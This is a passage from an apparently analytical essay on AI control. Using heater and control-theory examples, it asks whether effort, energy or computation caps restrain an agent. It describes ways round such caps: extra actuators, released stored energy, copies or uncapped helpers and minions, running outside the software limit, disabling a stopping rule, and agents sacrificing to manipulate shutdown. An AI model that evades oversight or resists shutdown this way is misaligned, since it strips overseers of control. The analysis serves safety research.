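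A short horizon also prevents the purchase. At δ = 0.9, δ⁵ is 0.59, so the agent carries on without saving. Without discounting, saving leads to 15 degree-months of error in total, so it is worthwhile only over more than 15 months. A predictive controller that looks 12 months ahead will never buy the radiator, even if it runs for decades, because each new plan also covers only 12 months. But the homeostat changed its connections without having a horizon. A short-sighted planner may still acquire new means if some other process alters the planner whenever it fails.

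Raising the radiator's price deters only the less patient agents. If it costs six times as much, the patience threshold for buying it rises only from 0.922 to 0.984, and the threshold stays below 1 at any finite price. To exclude patient agents as well, the designer has to make the radiator unaffordable however long the agent saves.

With a reference of 25 °C and no noise, *a* is zero and the agent has nothing to gain. Real rooms have draughts, so a designer might tell the agent to treat any error below half a degree as zero. That removes the reason to buy seals, but not the reason to buy a radiator when the reference is 31 °C. The tolerance must also cover the agent's uncertainty about its measurements. If there is a 1% chance that the thermometer is wrong by a degree, the expected error is 0.01 °C, and a very patient agent would pay to remove it, for the same reason that the paperclip agent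 built spare factories.

The remaining possibility is a stopping rule that, after say three months of error, lowers the reference to 30 °C or hands the problem to a person, as the slow loop of Wang and colleagues does. Its effect depends on which error the agent minimises. If the agent measures error against whatever reference is in force, it can expect the error to disappear after three months and has no reason to save. If it keeps measuring against 31 °C, the rule threatens its plan, because it would make the one-degree shortfall permanent.

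Thornley (2024) proved a related result in *The Shutdown Problem*. Under conditions that look innocuous, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate its shutdown button. The patience that makes an agent save for a radiator could therefore also lead it to make sacrifices to disable the stopping rule, so the rule is dependable only if the agent has no means of disabling it.

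## How new actuators enlarge what a capped agent can do

Engineers routinely bring in extra actuators, usually because the first one has reached its limit. The most common arrangement is split-range control, in which a single controller turns the error into an internal signal and a block of logic divides that signal's range among several actuators. As the signal rises, the first actuator opens fully and stays open while the next begins to open. Plants have used the method for more than 75 years, according to Reyes-Lúa and colleagues. Their simulated room has an electric heater as well as the hot-water one.

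### A second heater

The electric heater has a gain of 8 °C, so the settled temperature is

T = T_out + 12u₁ + 8u₂,

where u₁ is the opening of the hot-water valve and u₂ the output of the electric heater. Hot water is cheaper and comes first. The internal signal runs from 0 to 1. The hot-water valve opens as the signal goes from about 0.35 to 0.69, and the electric heater uses the range above that. (Lower values operate the two coolers.)

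Ten minutes into the simulation, the reference temperature rose from 18 to 23 °C, and hot water alone was enough. Fifty minutes later it rose to 31 °C, 1 °C more than hot water alone could achieve. The hot-water valve saturated, the electric heater came on, and the room reached the reference. The extra degree takes an eighth of the electric heater's output. In a second simulation, the reference stayed at 18 °C while the outdoor air fell to 2 °C. Hot water alone fell 4 °C short, and the electric heater supplied the rest at half power.

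While the hot-water valve is saturated, the running total of error keeps growing until it pushes the internal signal past 0.69, which turns on the electric heater. Reyes-Lúa and colleagues therefore advise using anti-windup only once all the actuators have saturated. The controller can bring in another actuator only in the way its designers specified.

The heaters need not share a controller. *Split parallel control*, by Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad, describes a house in which one controller runs the hot water with a reference of 23 °C and another runs the electric heating with a reference of 22 °C. On a very cold day the hot water saturates and the temperature falls towards 22 °C, which brings on the electric heating without any messages between the controllers.

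A third arrangement, valve position control, starts the second actuator before the first saturates. In *Multiple-Input Single-Output Control for Extending the Steady-State Operating Range*, Reyes-Lúa and Skogestad (2019) explain that the second actuator then keeps the first slightly short of its limit. An overseer who relied on a saturated valve as a sign that the agent might look for other means would get no warning.

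The extra actuator may already be doing another job. When the heater in Skogestad's cow barn is at 100% and the temperature has fallen to 0 °C, the control scheme takes over the ventilation fan and slows it to keep warmth in. Carbon dioxide can then rise above its usual limit of 1,000 parts per million. Skogestad added a second limit of 3,000 parts per million, at which air quality takes priority again and the scheme lets the barn get colder. Without this second limit, the temperature controller could have kept slowing the fan until the cows became ill, even though the heater never exceeded its maximum.

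### Separate caps and pooled caps

If each heater has its own cap of 1 and the outdoor air is at 18 °C, adding the electric heater raises the maximum room temperature from 30 to 38 °C. Each further heater raises the maximum again, even though every heater stays within its cap.

A pooled cap instead limits the total output, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. To run the electric heater at full total output, the agent must take output from the hot-water valve, where it would produce more heat. The agent therefore gets the most heat by leaving the electric heater off, and the maximum temperature stays at 30 °C.

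Now suppose the agent finds a heater with a gain of 30. It can shut the hot-water valve, use its whole allowance on the new heater and warm the room to 48 °C without breaking the pooled cap. The greatest possible rise is the sum of the gains if each heater has its own cap of 1, but only the largest single gain if they share a cap of 1. In this room, pooling therefore keeps extra heaters from raising the maximum temperature unless one has a higher gain than the rest.

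The result also depends on how the designer adds up the effort. If the cap applies to the sum of squares, small outputs use up very little of it. When ten hot-water heaters are each open to 0.316, the squares of their settings add up to 1, and together the heaters warm the room by almost 38 °C.

| Heaters (gain) | Maximum with a cap of 1 on each | Maximum if outputs may total 1 | Maximum if squared outputs may total 1 |
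|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water (12) | 30 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C |
| Hot water (12) and electric (8) | 38 °C | 30 °C | 32.4 °C |
| Ten hot-water heaters (12 each) | 138 °C | 30 °C | 55.9 °C |
| Hot water (12) and a new heater (30) | 60 °C | 48 °C | 50.3 °C |

A plain total is therefore the better safeguard against large numbers of heaters, provided someone can count them all. But even a plain total becomes somewhat less effective when the agent is trying to control more than one quantity.

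### Two rooms and one duct

In a simple example, two rooms share an air duct that can blow warm or cool air and always changes both rooms' temperatures by the same amount. Over each time step, the first room keeps 50% of its difference from the outdoor temperature and the second keeps 40%. The agent wants the first room to be 1 °C warmer than outdoors and the second 1 °C cooler.

Control theorists write such a system as

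x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k).

Here x(k) lists the two temperature differences at step k, the matrix A describes how they fade, and u(k) lists the actuators' outputs. Each column of B gives the effect of one actuator. A is diag(0.5, 0.4), which has the two fractions on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and B is the single column (1, 1).

The effort needed to reach a target depends on a matrix called the controllability Gramian,

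W = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(Aᵀ)² + … .

It adds up the influence of outputs at the last step, the step before that, and so on. If W has an inverse, the least energy that takes the system from rest to a target x is

xᵀW⁻¹x.

*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) gives this formula and the outputs that achieve the minimum. Energy here is the sum of the squared outputs over every actuator and every step, so a limit on it is a pooled cap on squared outputs. With an energy cap of E, the reachable set is all x for which xᵀW⁻¹x is at most E. For two rooms, this set is the inside of an ellipse.

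If the agent has unlimited time, each entry of W is a geometric series:

W₁₁ = 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.3333

W₁₂ = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

W₂₂ = 1/(1 − 0.16) = 1.1905

For the target (1, −1), the formula becomes

(W₁₁ + W₂₂ + 2W₁₂)/(W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂²) = 5.024/0.0248 ≈ 203.

Warming both rooms by 1 °C takes an energy of only 0.96. Warming one and cooling the other takes so much more because the agent cannot heat or cool them separately through the duct. It has to rely on the second room losing warmth faster. The plan that uses the least energy blows warm air for many steps, reaching an output of 7.9 two steps before the last, and then switches to cold air at 5.8 for the last step. By then the first room has kept enough extra warmth to finish above the outdoor temperature, while the second finishes below it.

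If the agent also gets a small unit that heats or cools only the second room, B gains the column (0, 1). W₂₂ doubles to 2.381, the other entries stay the same, and the minimum energy falls to 6.214/1.612, or about 3.9. The unit and the duct each change the second room by 1 °C per unit of output, so the saving comes from being able to change one room without the other rather than from greater strength. For any energy cap, the area of the reachable set grows about eightfold. The energy needed to warm both rooms equally falls only from 0.96 to 0.75, because the duct could already do that efficiently.

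Capping the actuators' total output does not prevent this. With the duct alone, reaching (1, −1) takes outputs whose absolute values sum to at least 26.8. With the small unit, the sum falls to 3, because in the last step the duct can warm both rooms by 1 °C while the unit cools the second by 2 °C. A pooled cap of 10 would therefore stop the agent from reaching the target before it acquired the unit, but not afterwards. Pooling keeps an agent from extending its reach by adding actuators that all push on the same quantity, but a new actuator that pushes in a different direction can still enlarge the reachable set.

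In this model, an added actuator can never raise the minimum energy, because the agent can leave it switched off and follow any earlier plan using the same energy as before. Algebraically, the new actuator adds its own Gramian V to W. Since xᵀVx is never negative, this can only lower the minimum energy xᵀW⁻¹x or leave it unchanged, whatever the target.

This assumes that the new actuator takes no resources to acquire, does not change A, and is used well. In practice, extra actuators sometimes make control worse. In one simulation by Forsman and colleagues, two aggressively tuned controllers with references close together fell into a lasting oscillation, though each was stable by itself. A designer should not rely on such poor control for safety, since better tuning removes it.

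### How quickly the required energy falls

An extra actuator can make a far bigger difference in large systems than in the two rooms. Pasqualetti and colleagues studied networks in which each node has a value that its neighbours influence, and an agent can push directly on only some of the nodes. They measured how hard a network is to control by the most energy needed to reach any target of a standard size.

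Their simplest example is a one-way chain in which each node passes half its value to the next. An agent that controls only the first node needs an energy of 4^(n−1) to set the last of n nodes to 1. For 20 nodes, that is about 270 billion. If the agent also controls the eleventh node, the hardest target needs about 260,000, roughly a million times less. If it controls every node, the hardest target needs an energy of 1.

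They also proved a general lower bound for stable networks whose links have equal strength in both directions. With n nodes, of which the agent controls m, the energy for the hardest target is at least

(1 − λ²)/λ^(2(⌈n/m⌉ − 1)).

Here λ, which is less than 1, is the fraction of the slowest-fading disturbance that survives each step, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For a network of 100 nodes with λ = 0.5, the lower bound on energy is about 3 × 10⁵⁹ when the agent controls one node, 197,000 when it controls 10, 192 when it controls 20 and 3 when it controls 50. The true energy may be higher. To keep the energy bounded as such a network grows, the agent must control more nodes in proportion to the network's size. In simulations based on a 118-node power grid, a social network and a spreading epidemic, the energy dropped abruptly once the number of controlled nodes passed a threshold.

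In *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) similarly estimated that the energy for the hardest direction grows like e^(N/N_D), where N is the number of nodes and N_D the number the agent drives directly. In a network of 100 nodes, driving 10 instead of 5 would reduce this energy from on the order of e²⁰ to e¹⁰, a factor of about 22,000. They reported excellent agreement between their prediction and several real networks. When an agent drives a single node, the energies for different directions span more than a hundred orders of magnitude.

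Yan and colleagues suggest that states that take this much energy to reach may give natural systems a way to avoid undesirable conditions. An energy cap on an artificial agent would use the same effect, but it would work only if the agent did not gain control of more nodes. *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (2015) calls a network practically controllable when inputs of bounded energy can steer it. Under a fixed cap, adding a few inputs may be enough to make a network practically controllable.

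However, having few actuators is not always a protection. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes a ring-shaped network with suitably unequal links that an agent can control from one node, using energy that does not grow with the size of the ring. It also discusses a study of brain networks with 90 regions, in which the energy needed varied by orders of magnitude depending on which region received the input. Driving a well-chosen set of about 10% of the regions took about as little energy as driving all 90. Many of the most connected regions link mainly to one another, so choosing only those was inefficient. A designer who counts an agent's actuators without checking where they connect could therefore badly misjudge what it can do.

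Most of this work assumes linear behaviour, which in real systems usually holds only for small changes around a stable state. *Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks* (2026) drops that assumption. In its simulations, control generally needed less energy when the least connected nodes received actuators first, but starting with the most connected nodes gave better accuracy when there were few actuators. Strengthening the links between nodes did not keep reducing the number of actuators needed to satisfy limits on both error and energy.

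The figures for the hardest target also overstate the difficulty for an agent with a narrow goal. The expected energy rises exponentially with the number of nodes whose final values matter (*Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks*, 2018). An agent that cares only about one room's temperature has one such value, so it may need far less energy than the general case requires. A cap that would stop it from controlling the whole network might not stop it from reaching that temperature.

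### Releasing energy that the agent does not supply

A heater's gain depends on where the designer measures effort, although it has been treated as fixed so far. Reyes-Lúa and Skogestad model a different room in units of power, where every 400 W of heat from either heater raises the settled temperature by 1 °C. Hot water can supply up to 3 kW, enough to add 7.5 °C, and electric heating up to 4 kW, enough to add 10 °C. The electric heater therefore has the higher gain if effort is measured as a fraction of full output, but the two gains are equal if it is measured in watts of heat.

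Suppose a small motor turns the hot-water valve and draws 5 W while turning it. The gain measured at the motor is 1.5 °C per watt, 600 times the gain measured at the radiator. Almost all the heat comes from a boiler, and once the valve is open, heat keeps flowing into the room after the motor has stopped. An energy cap on the motor would limit how often the agent could adjust the valve but not how much heat entered the room.

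A relay, a switch operated by a small current, separates effort from effect in the same way. The current that closes its contacts can be tiny compared with the current that then flows through them. Ashby described the relay in the homeostat as a "tap" through which settings from the table of random numbers reached the magnets. The relay did not produce those settings, just as the motor does not produce heat. In both cases, a small action determines whether something much larger gets through.

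Messages can have a higher gain still. The electrical energy in a text asking the building manager for more heat is unrelated to the output of the boiler the manager then turns up. A command to an ordinary heating system, which makes no decisions of its own, works the same way. If the designer's meter records only the length of messages, "raise the boiler by 1 °C" and "raise the boiler by 9 °C" count as the same effort.

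A limit on computation can also leave out the work that tools do. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, compared language models that can run Python programs with models that can only write text. They gave both a budget of tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. The budget covered the prompt, the model's text and everything that passed to and from the tool, but not the computation inside the tool. In one of their examples, the task is to check each of ten million numbers. Writing out every check takes many millions of tokens, while writing a program that loops through the numbers takes a few dozen.

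Lin and Xu proved that, for large enough problems, a tool-using model can carry out, within its budget, every strategy available to a text-only model and some that are not. Half of the proof matches the argument about the unused actuator, since a model with a tool can do everything it could do before by not using the tool. The other half relies on short programs that start long computations. In experiments on competition mathematics, the tool-using model solved clearly more problems than the text-only model when each had several attempts. The advantage extended to problems that depended more on abstract insight than on calculation.

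Despite the proof, a limit on computation can still be useful if the designer also meters the interpreter. Checking ten million numbers would then count as ten million checks, however short the program. Similarly, a heater has to supply 12 kW to warm the room by 30 °C, so if the designer measures heat where it enters the room, a 3 kW limit stops the heater from adding more than 7.5 °C. Measuring closer to the effect removes the advantage of a high gain, but the designer then needs a meter on every path by which heat or computation can enter, including any that the agent opens later.

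### When a cap would still bind

If the room's temperature depends linearly on the actuators' outputs, a pooled cap does guarantee a limit on how much the agent can warm the room. That limit is GU, where U is the largest total output the cap allows and G is the highest gain of any actuator the agent has or could obtain. To keep the room at or below 30 °C when it is 18 °C outdoors, the designer needs GU to be no more than 12 °C.

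With G fixed at 12, the cap can be 1 and the original heater keeps its full range. If the agent might acquire a heater with a gain of 30, the cap has to be 0.4, and the original heater can then warm the room only to 22.8 °C. If a gain of 1,200 is possible, the cap has to be 0.01, and the original heater adds only about a tenth of a degree. The designer must set the cap for the most powerful actuator the agent might acquire, which makes the agent weaker at its ordinary work even if it never looks for one. If the gain has no known upper limit, no positive cap is safe.

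As the two rooms showed, bounding the gain is not enough when several quantities matter. The designer must also keep the list of actuators fixed or work out the reachable set for every actuator the agent might add. If each actuator has its own cap, the list must stay fixed even when only one quantity matters, because ten heaters of ordinary gain can take the room to 138 °C.

The remaining condition concerns energy already stored within the agent's reach. By conservation of energy, the extra heat that enters the room cannot exceed what the agent supplies plus what its actions release from elsewhere. An agent that can supply only 1 kWh can keep Reyes-Lúa and Skogestad's room 1 °C warmer for two and a half hours. If it can also light a stove holding 10 kg of dry firewood, using a match that takes up almost none of its energy cap, it can release roughly 40 kWh more, enough to keep the room 1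 °C warmer for another 100 hours (ignoring heat lost up the chimney).

A cap can still bind an agent that releases stored energy if something the agent cannot change limits how fast the energy comes out, and if the release stops when the agent's action does. The valve on Skogestad's gas well holds back a very large amount of energy, but the size of the valve and pipe limits the flow, and closing the valve stops it. The firewood, by contrast, keeps burning after the match goes out, and the fire may spread to fuel that the designer never considered.

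A thermostat wired to one heater can meet all these conditions. A software agent that can send messages and run programs usually cannot, because most of what it achieves comes from electricity, computation and labour supplied by other people and machines. Its designer would need to know how much activity each permitted message could trigger, which is especially hard to predict when the recipient chooses how to act on it.

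## Delegating the work to helpers

An agent that texts a building manager for more heat has delegated the job. Its own effort ends with the message, and the manager measures the temperature and provides the heat. A helper (often called a "subagent" in the literature) can also be a machine the agent builds or a program it starts. Unlike an extra heater, which only lets the agent do more, a helper makes its own decisions, so it also lets the agent attend to more.

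In the last chapters of his 1956 book, Ashby considered how much a regulator can gain by delegating work to helpers. His answer looks odd at first because he had already proved that a regulator of fixed capacity has an absolute limit.

### How a limited regulator can build a stronger one

The limit is the law of requisite variety. When every disturbance needs a different response, a regulator with four responses to twelve disturbances leaves at least three outcomes. Ashby also states the law in logarithms. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the logarithms of the numbers of disturbances, responses and outcomes, then

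V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

A regulator can correct no more disturbance than the information it can carry from the disturbances to its responses. Both can be measured in bits, where one bit is a single choice between two options. Ashby wrote that, by this measure, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power".

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) illustrates the law with a heating system too weak for a blizzard, which treats a shortage of heat as a shortage of variety. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two and note that a regulator with strong enough actuators can still fail because too little information gets through. A helper can make up for a shortage of either actuator strength or information.

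A regulator can work through other regulators, as a dictator works through other people. Suppose somebody has to correct the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year, each time choosing whether to raise or lower it. That takes 36,500 bits of choice. Ashby supposes that the same person could build a thermostat with 1,000 bits of choice. The thermostat then makes all the corrections. After ten days it has supplied as many bits as went into building it, and after a year about 36 times as many.

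This is consistent with the law because the information about each disturbance goes from the water to the thermostat without ever passing through the builder. In another of Ashby's examples, twenty men have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. There may be too few men to work the controls in every room, but enough to maintain air conditioners that do so. The men then correct faults in the machines, which compensate for changes in the weather.

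Ashby compares this to a crane. The driver's arm can't lift a locomotive, and conservation of energy means the arm's work can't be multiplied directly. But the arm can move a lever that releases energy from burning coal. Ashby's simplest example of an amplifier is a boy who moves heavy weights by having his father lift them. Ashby thought a crane's designer should remember that nothing is really being amplified, while its user should treat the amplification as real. Someone who wants to limit what the boy can move should take the user's view, because capping the boy's effort doesn't reduce his father's strength.

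The law therefore limits what a regulator can do itself, but not the capacity of a regulator that it builds. The builder does need something to draw on, such as energy, components or somebody else's design. In Ashby's plainest example, the mains voltage fluctuates hundreds of times a second and threatens a piece of equipment. The owner could never correct the fluctuations by hand, but can choose from a catalogue listing a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. Choosing one of the three items takes only 1.6 bits, and the stabiliser then corrects the fluctuations for as long as it lasts. The manufacturer supplied almost all the design, so an agent with a cap on its control effort can get a great deal done with very little effort if the catalogue is good enough.

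### When every helper gets its own cap

A designer might expect helpers to be harmless if each is under the same cap as the agent that started it. Suppose the agent starts ten helpers and each of those starts ten more. There are now

1 + 10 + 100 = 111

agents, and together they may use 111 times the effort that the designer allowed. Another generation makes it 1,111. If each agent starts *b* helpers (with *b* at least 2) and this goes on for *g* generations, the total is (*b*^(*g*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1).

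Copies of an agent can get around an energy cap even if they share one heater. Suppose each agent may use the hot-water heater each day for the equivalent of two hours with the valve fully open. One agent can hold the room at 23 °C for 4.8 hours, so five agents working in shifts can hold it there all day. Twelve agents can keep the valve fully open all day and the room at 30 °C. A meter on the valve would show 24 hours at full opening, but each agent's record would show only the two hours it is allowed.

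Counting the energy used to start each helper against an agent's cap slows this growth but may not stop it. If starting a helper takes a tenth of the cap, the first agent and its ten helpers use all their energy starting others, but the hundred newest agents still have their full allowances. If it takes six tenths, each agent can start only one helper and has four tenths left for heating, so each new agent in the chain adds another four tenths. Growth within a day stops only when starting a helper takes at least as much energy as the helper's whole cap. Even then, an agent whose allowance renews daily can use one day's allowance to start a helper that is useful every day after. Software helpers usually take far less to start, since a single command may be enough to run another copy of a program.

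All these totals hold only if each helper has a cap. An agent may do better with a helper that has none.

### Why a modest agent might build an ambitious one

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that having modest goals does not prevent this. He describes a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is an expected utility of 9. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips. A maximiser would go on to make more, and a maximiser with bounded utility might keep counting the ones it had.

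If the satisficer can rewrite its own code, however, turning itself into a maximiser is an easy way to pass the threshold. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one, so

E(U, if a maximiser is in charge) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer is in charge).

When the satisficer's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, Armstrong concluded, the rewrite is the easier route.

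Readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold gains nothing by changing. That is right, and it makes the word "want" in the title too strong. The inequality shows that a satisficer may accept becoming a maximiser, not that it must prefer to. A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case in which it must. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she may take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she can expect only

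½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below her threshold. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and could expect 9. Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the show starts.

Another reader answered that Sally would not have to rewrite herself if she could commit to a strategy in advance. She would still refuse the 9 paperclips, and Armstrong inferred that such a satisficer would often behave as a maximiser anyway. Sally could also meet her target without changing herself by sending a friend who always holds out for the bigger prize.

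Much of the remaining disagreement was about definitions. Armstrong's satisficer applies its threshold to the expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 of them, because the expected number is 10. Several readers preferred to cap the utility function so that no outcome counts for more than nine paperclips. That agent rejects the gamble and has no reason to become an unbounded maximiser. Armstrong replied that it is already a maximiser of a bounded function. Such agents share the weakness of the agent that built spare factories, since a slightly higher chance of success always counts as an improvement.

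One reader suggested also setting an upper limit, so that the agent aims for an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11. Turning itself into a paperclip maximiser would then overshoot. The designs in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* similarly try to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. This rules out a helper that produces as much as it can, but still allows one that goes to extreme lengths to hit the target, because limiting the result does not limit the work that goes into it.

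The comment most relevant to an effort cap came from a reader who had written about the problem in 2009. He was less worried that satisficers would change themselves than that they would build a maximising "minion", since this is often a simple and effective way to satisfice. The minion may keep working after its maker is satisfied, and an agent can build one even if it cannot change its own code. Another commenter suggested limiting such agents' time and resources as a normal precaution, but if those limits apply only to the agent, they don't constrain the minion.

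### A strong helper can be the low-effort choice

Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, developed the point in *Mild optimization*, an article on agents that do a limited job and then stop. The article gives the example of asking a powerful AI to paint one car pink. Suppose the AI accepts any policy with at least a 95% chance of success. A modest policy passes, but so does one that raises the chance to 99.999999% by extreme means, and so does building a maximiser to do the painting. Such an agent is reflectively consistent, meaning that it approves of its own way of making decisions, but it is not reflectively stable, because it also approves of other ways.

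An obvious repair, requiring that the agent not try too hard, may fail because the effort that goes into building a helper has no fixed relation to the effort the helper then exerts. According to Arbital, building a second AI may itself take little effort, just as clever people who get lazy write a program because that is easier than doing the job.

A penalty on the agent's own effort can even make delegation the best plan. With a reference of 31 °C and outdoor air at 18 °C, the controller that minimises *e*² + 144*u*² opens the valve to 0.54 when it works the valve itself. The room settles at 24.5 °C, and the total penalty is 84.5. If the controller can ask a helper to open the valve fully, and the formula penalises only the controller's own *u*, the room reaches 30 °C and the total falls to 1 plus the penalty for the request. About half of the reduction comes from avoiding the effort penalty,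 which was meant to restrain the controller.

According to Arbital, a helper's optimisation should count against the agent that built it, though an equally mild helper might be acceptable. It is hard to say where the counting should begin. Even a thermostat steers part of the world toward a particular temperature, and nobody would want to forbid installing one. There are many intermediate steps between a thermostat and a second AI, and at many points it is as easy to have a program take the best option it finds as to have it take one that is merely good.

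### Quantilizers

According to Arbital, the quantilizer is one design that might avoid the problem. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). The paper's abstract describes a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a list of possible actions with the probability that some trusted source, such as a human expert, would take each. It ranks the actions by utility and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a fraction *q*. It then picks among those at random. Ignoring ties at the boundary, an action *a* with base probability *b*(*a*) has a new probability of

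*b*(*a*)/*q* if it is among the best, and 0 otherwise.

With *q* at 1%, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as the expert to take any given action. If the expert would build an unrestrained helper once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would build one at most once in 10,000, while a maximiser would build one every time if that scored best. The same factor applies to harm that nobody thought to measure, so the quantilizer causes at most 100 times as much of it on average as the expert does. *When to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing achieves the highest utility of any rule that respects such a limit on probabilities, which Taylor had proved in the original paper.

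The design is said to escape the argument about satisficers because passing a threshold is no longer enough to make an action acceptable. The probability that it becomes a maximiser, or starts one, stays within the same factor of the probability that the expert would have done so. Arbital adds that a strong optimiser narrows the future to one particular outcome, and that a quantilizer avoids this.

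The protection depends on how rarely the base distribution delegates. If the expert starts a helper in one decision out of a hundred, a quantilizer that can make any action up to 100 times as likely could start one every time. A comment under *Explained simply: quantilizers* says people would build one today by sampling many answers from a language model they believe to be safe, scoring them, and outputting one of the highest-scoring. How often that quantilizer delegates depends on how often the model's answers involve delegating, and they often will if the model has learned from programmers.

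The quantilizer's mild selection doesn't help much either. Keeping the top 1% amounts to about 6.6 bits of selection, and Ashby's equipment owner needed only 1.6 bits to find the mains stabiliser. The limit also applies to each decision separately. If the chance of building the helper is 1 in 10,000 per decision, an agent that makes 1,000 independent decisions has a 9.5% chance of building it at least once.

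### Putting a price on thinking

Megan Kinniment proposed a restraint on the search for plans in her essay *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*. The essay is about agents whose thinking is a physical process in the same world that their goals are about, such as a program running on a chip. The designer can make such an agent's utility depend on that process, for example by subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses. The agent then has reason to keep searching only if it expects the improvement in its plan to outweigh the added penalty.

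Kinniment explains the effect with a ticket machine. Each ticket costs *c* and shows a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The player may buy any number of tickets and finally cashes in the highest. Suppose the best ticket so far shows *x*. The next one improves on it only if its number *y* is above *x*, and the gain is then *y* − *x*. Averaged over all possible tickets, the gain is

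∫ₓ¹ (*y* − *x*) d*y* = (1 − *x*)²/2.

The player should stop when this is no more than *c*, that is, when

*x* ≥ 1 − √(2*c*).

The player only needs to look one ticket ahead. The best ticket so far never gets worse, so once another ticket is not worth its price, no later one will be. If a ticket costs more than 0.5, the player should not buy even the first.

If the tickets are possible plans and *c* is the utility lost by evaluating one, the agent takes the first plan that passes a threshold. It behaves as a satisficer towards plans even though it is maximising its total utility, including what it loses by searching. Kinniment suggests that such an agent may be reflectively stable by default, since its mildness doesn't conflict with maximising. She adds that in some cases it would do best to switch itself off once more thinking was no longer worthwhile.

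Delegation is the weak point, and Kinniment considers it at length. If the penalty covers only the computation the agent does itself, the agent can have another machine do the thinking. A wider definition is difficult because it should cover the thinking of helpers and successors, but not all the thinking that humans do from then on. She expects any practical version to have such gaps, and expects plans that use them to score extremely well.

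She argues that even a poor measure makes delegation somewhat less likely. Before the agent has delegated anything, its own thinking still counts as effort, so it takes the first plan that is good enough, which is probably an ordinary one. The ticket machine example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one plan in a thousand is a delegation with a full score of 1, and the other plans' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

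| Cost of evaluating a plan | Agent stops at about | Plans evaluated on average | Chance that it picks a delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

A higher price for thinking clearly makes escape less likely in any one search. But it has to keep working in every search after that. If the chance of escape is *p* at each step, the chance that the agent has escaped by step *n* is

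1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63%. At the 0.5% in the top row of the table, it is over 99%. To keep it below 1% for 1,000 steps, *p* must be no more than about one in 100,000. Kinniment makes this argument and concludes that the designer needs a very low chance per step, a limited number of steps or some additional safeguard. She also warns that the change could be abrupt, because a partial escape makes thinking take less effort, so the agent searches harder and becomes more likely to escape completely.

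The table also assumes that a delegation is worth no more than the best ordinary plan. If the agent knows that delegations exist and are worth *B*, it does better to keep searching for one whenever 0.001 × (*B* − 1) exceeds the cost of evaluating a plan. At a cost of 0.02, this is true for any *B* above 21, and the agent searches until it finds a delegation. An agent that already knows how to start a helper does not have to search.

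A commenter pointed out that the agent could build a copy of itself without the constraint, since it wants to think efficiently but does not care whether its copies do. Kinniment replied that this is the sort of gaming she had in mind, and that even a bad measure might make it less likely. Her reply holds for agents that come across delegation by chance, early on and over a small number of decisions. Another reader proposed penalizing the use of negentropy, roughly the usable order that every physical process consumes, instead of computation, and thought this would truly bound the system. That may be true if the penalty covers everything the agent sets in motion, but somebody would then have to trace all of it, which is the original difficulty.

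### What a copy inherits

How much this matters depends on whether a helper inherits the limits of the agent that made it. Thornley (2025) faces the same question about shutdown in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, which proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. Such an agent would never give up anything to make a later shutdown more likely. It might still create new agents to help with its work, and those agents might resist being shut down.

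Thornley answers that an agent can easily copy itself exactly but would find it hard to make altered copies. If it copies its own parameters, the numbers set by training, its helpers will have the same attitude to shutdown. To get equally capable helpers that lack this attitude, the agent would probably have to set up a training process, and would then have its own problem of getting them to do what it wants. Overseers could also watch for attempts to create such helpers more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

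This argument works well for shutdown but carries over badly to an effort cap. A hundred exact copies of an agent that does not resist shutdown will not resist it either. But if the agent keeps its effort to 1, the hundred copies can use 100 between them, even though each inherits the cap perfectly. Exact copying, the easy case for Thornley, is the case that produces 111 caps of effort. For the limit to carry over, the inherited trait would have to refer to the total, for instance a disposition to count the effort of all copies as one's own.

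Whether a cap still binds a copy of the agent also depends on where the cap is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. The stop on a valve limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't limit a copy of the agent connected to a different valve. Similarly, a limit in the software around a model, such as a counter that ends its session after a set number of steps, is absent when the model runs somewhere else without that software. Only a restraint trained into the model's parameters is copied with them, and that kind of restraint affects what the agent will do.

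A capped agent that can hire a person or use another developer's model can delegate without training anything, so the difficulty of altering a copy does not stop it. It is like Ashby's equipment owner, who has a catalogue of machines that other people have designed.

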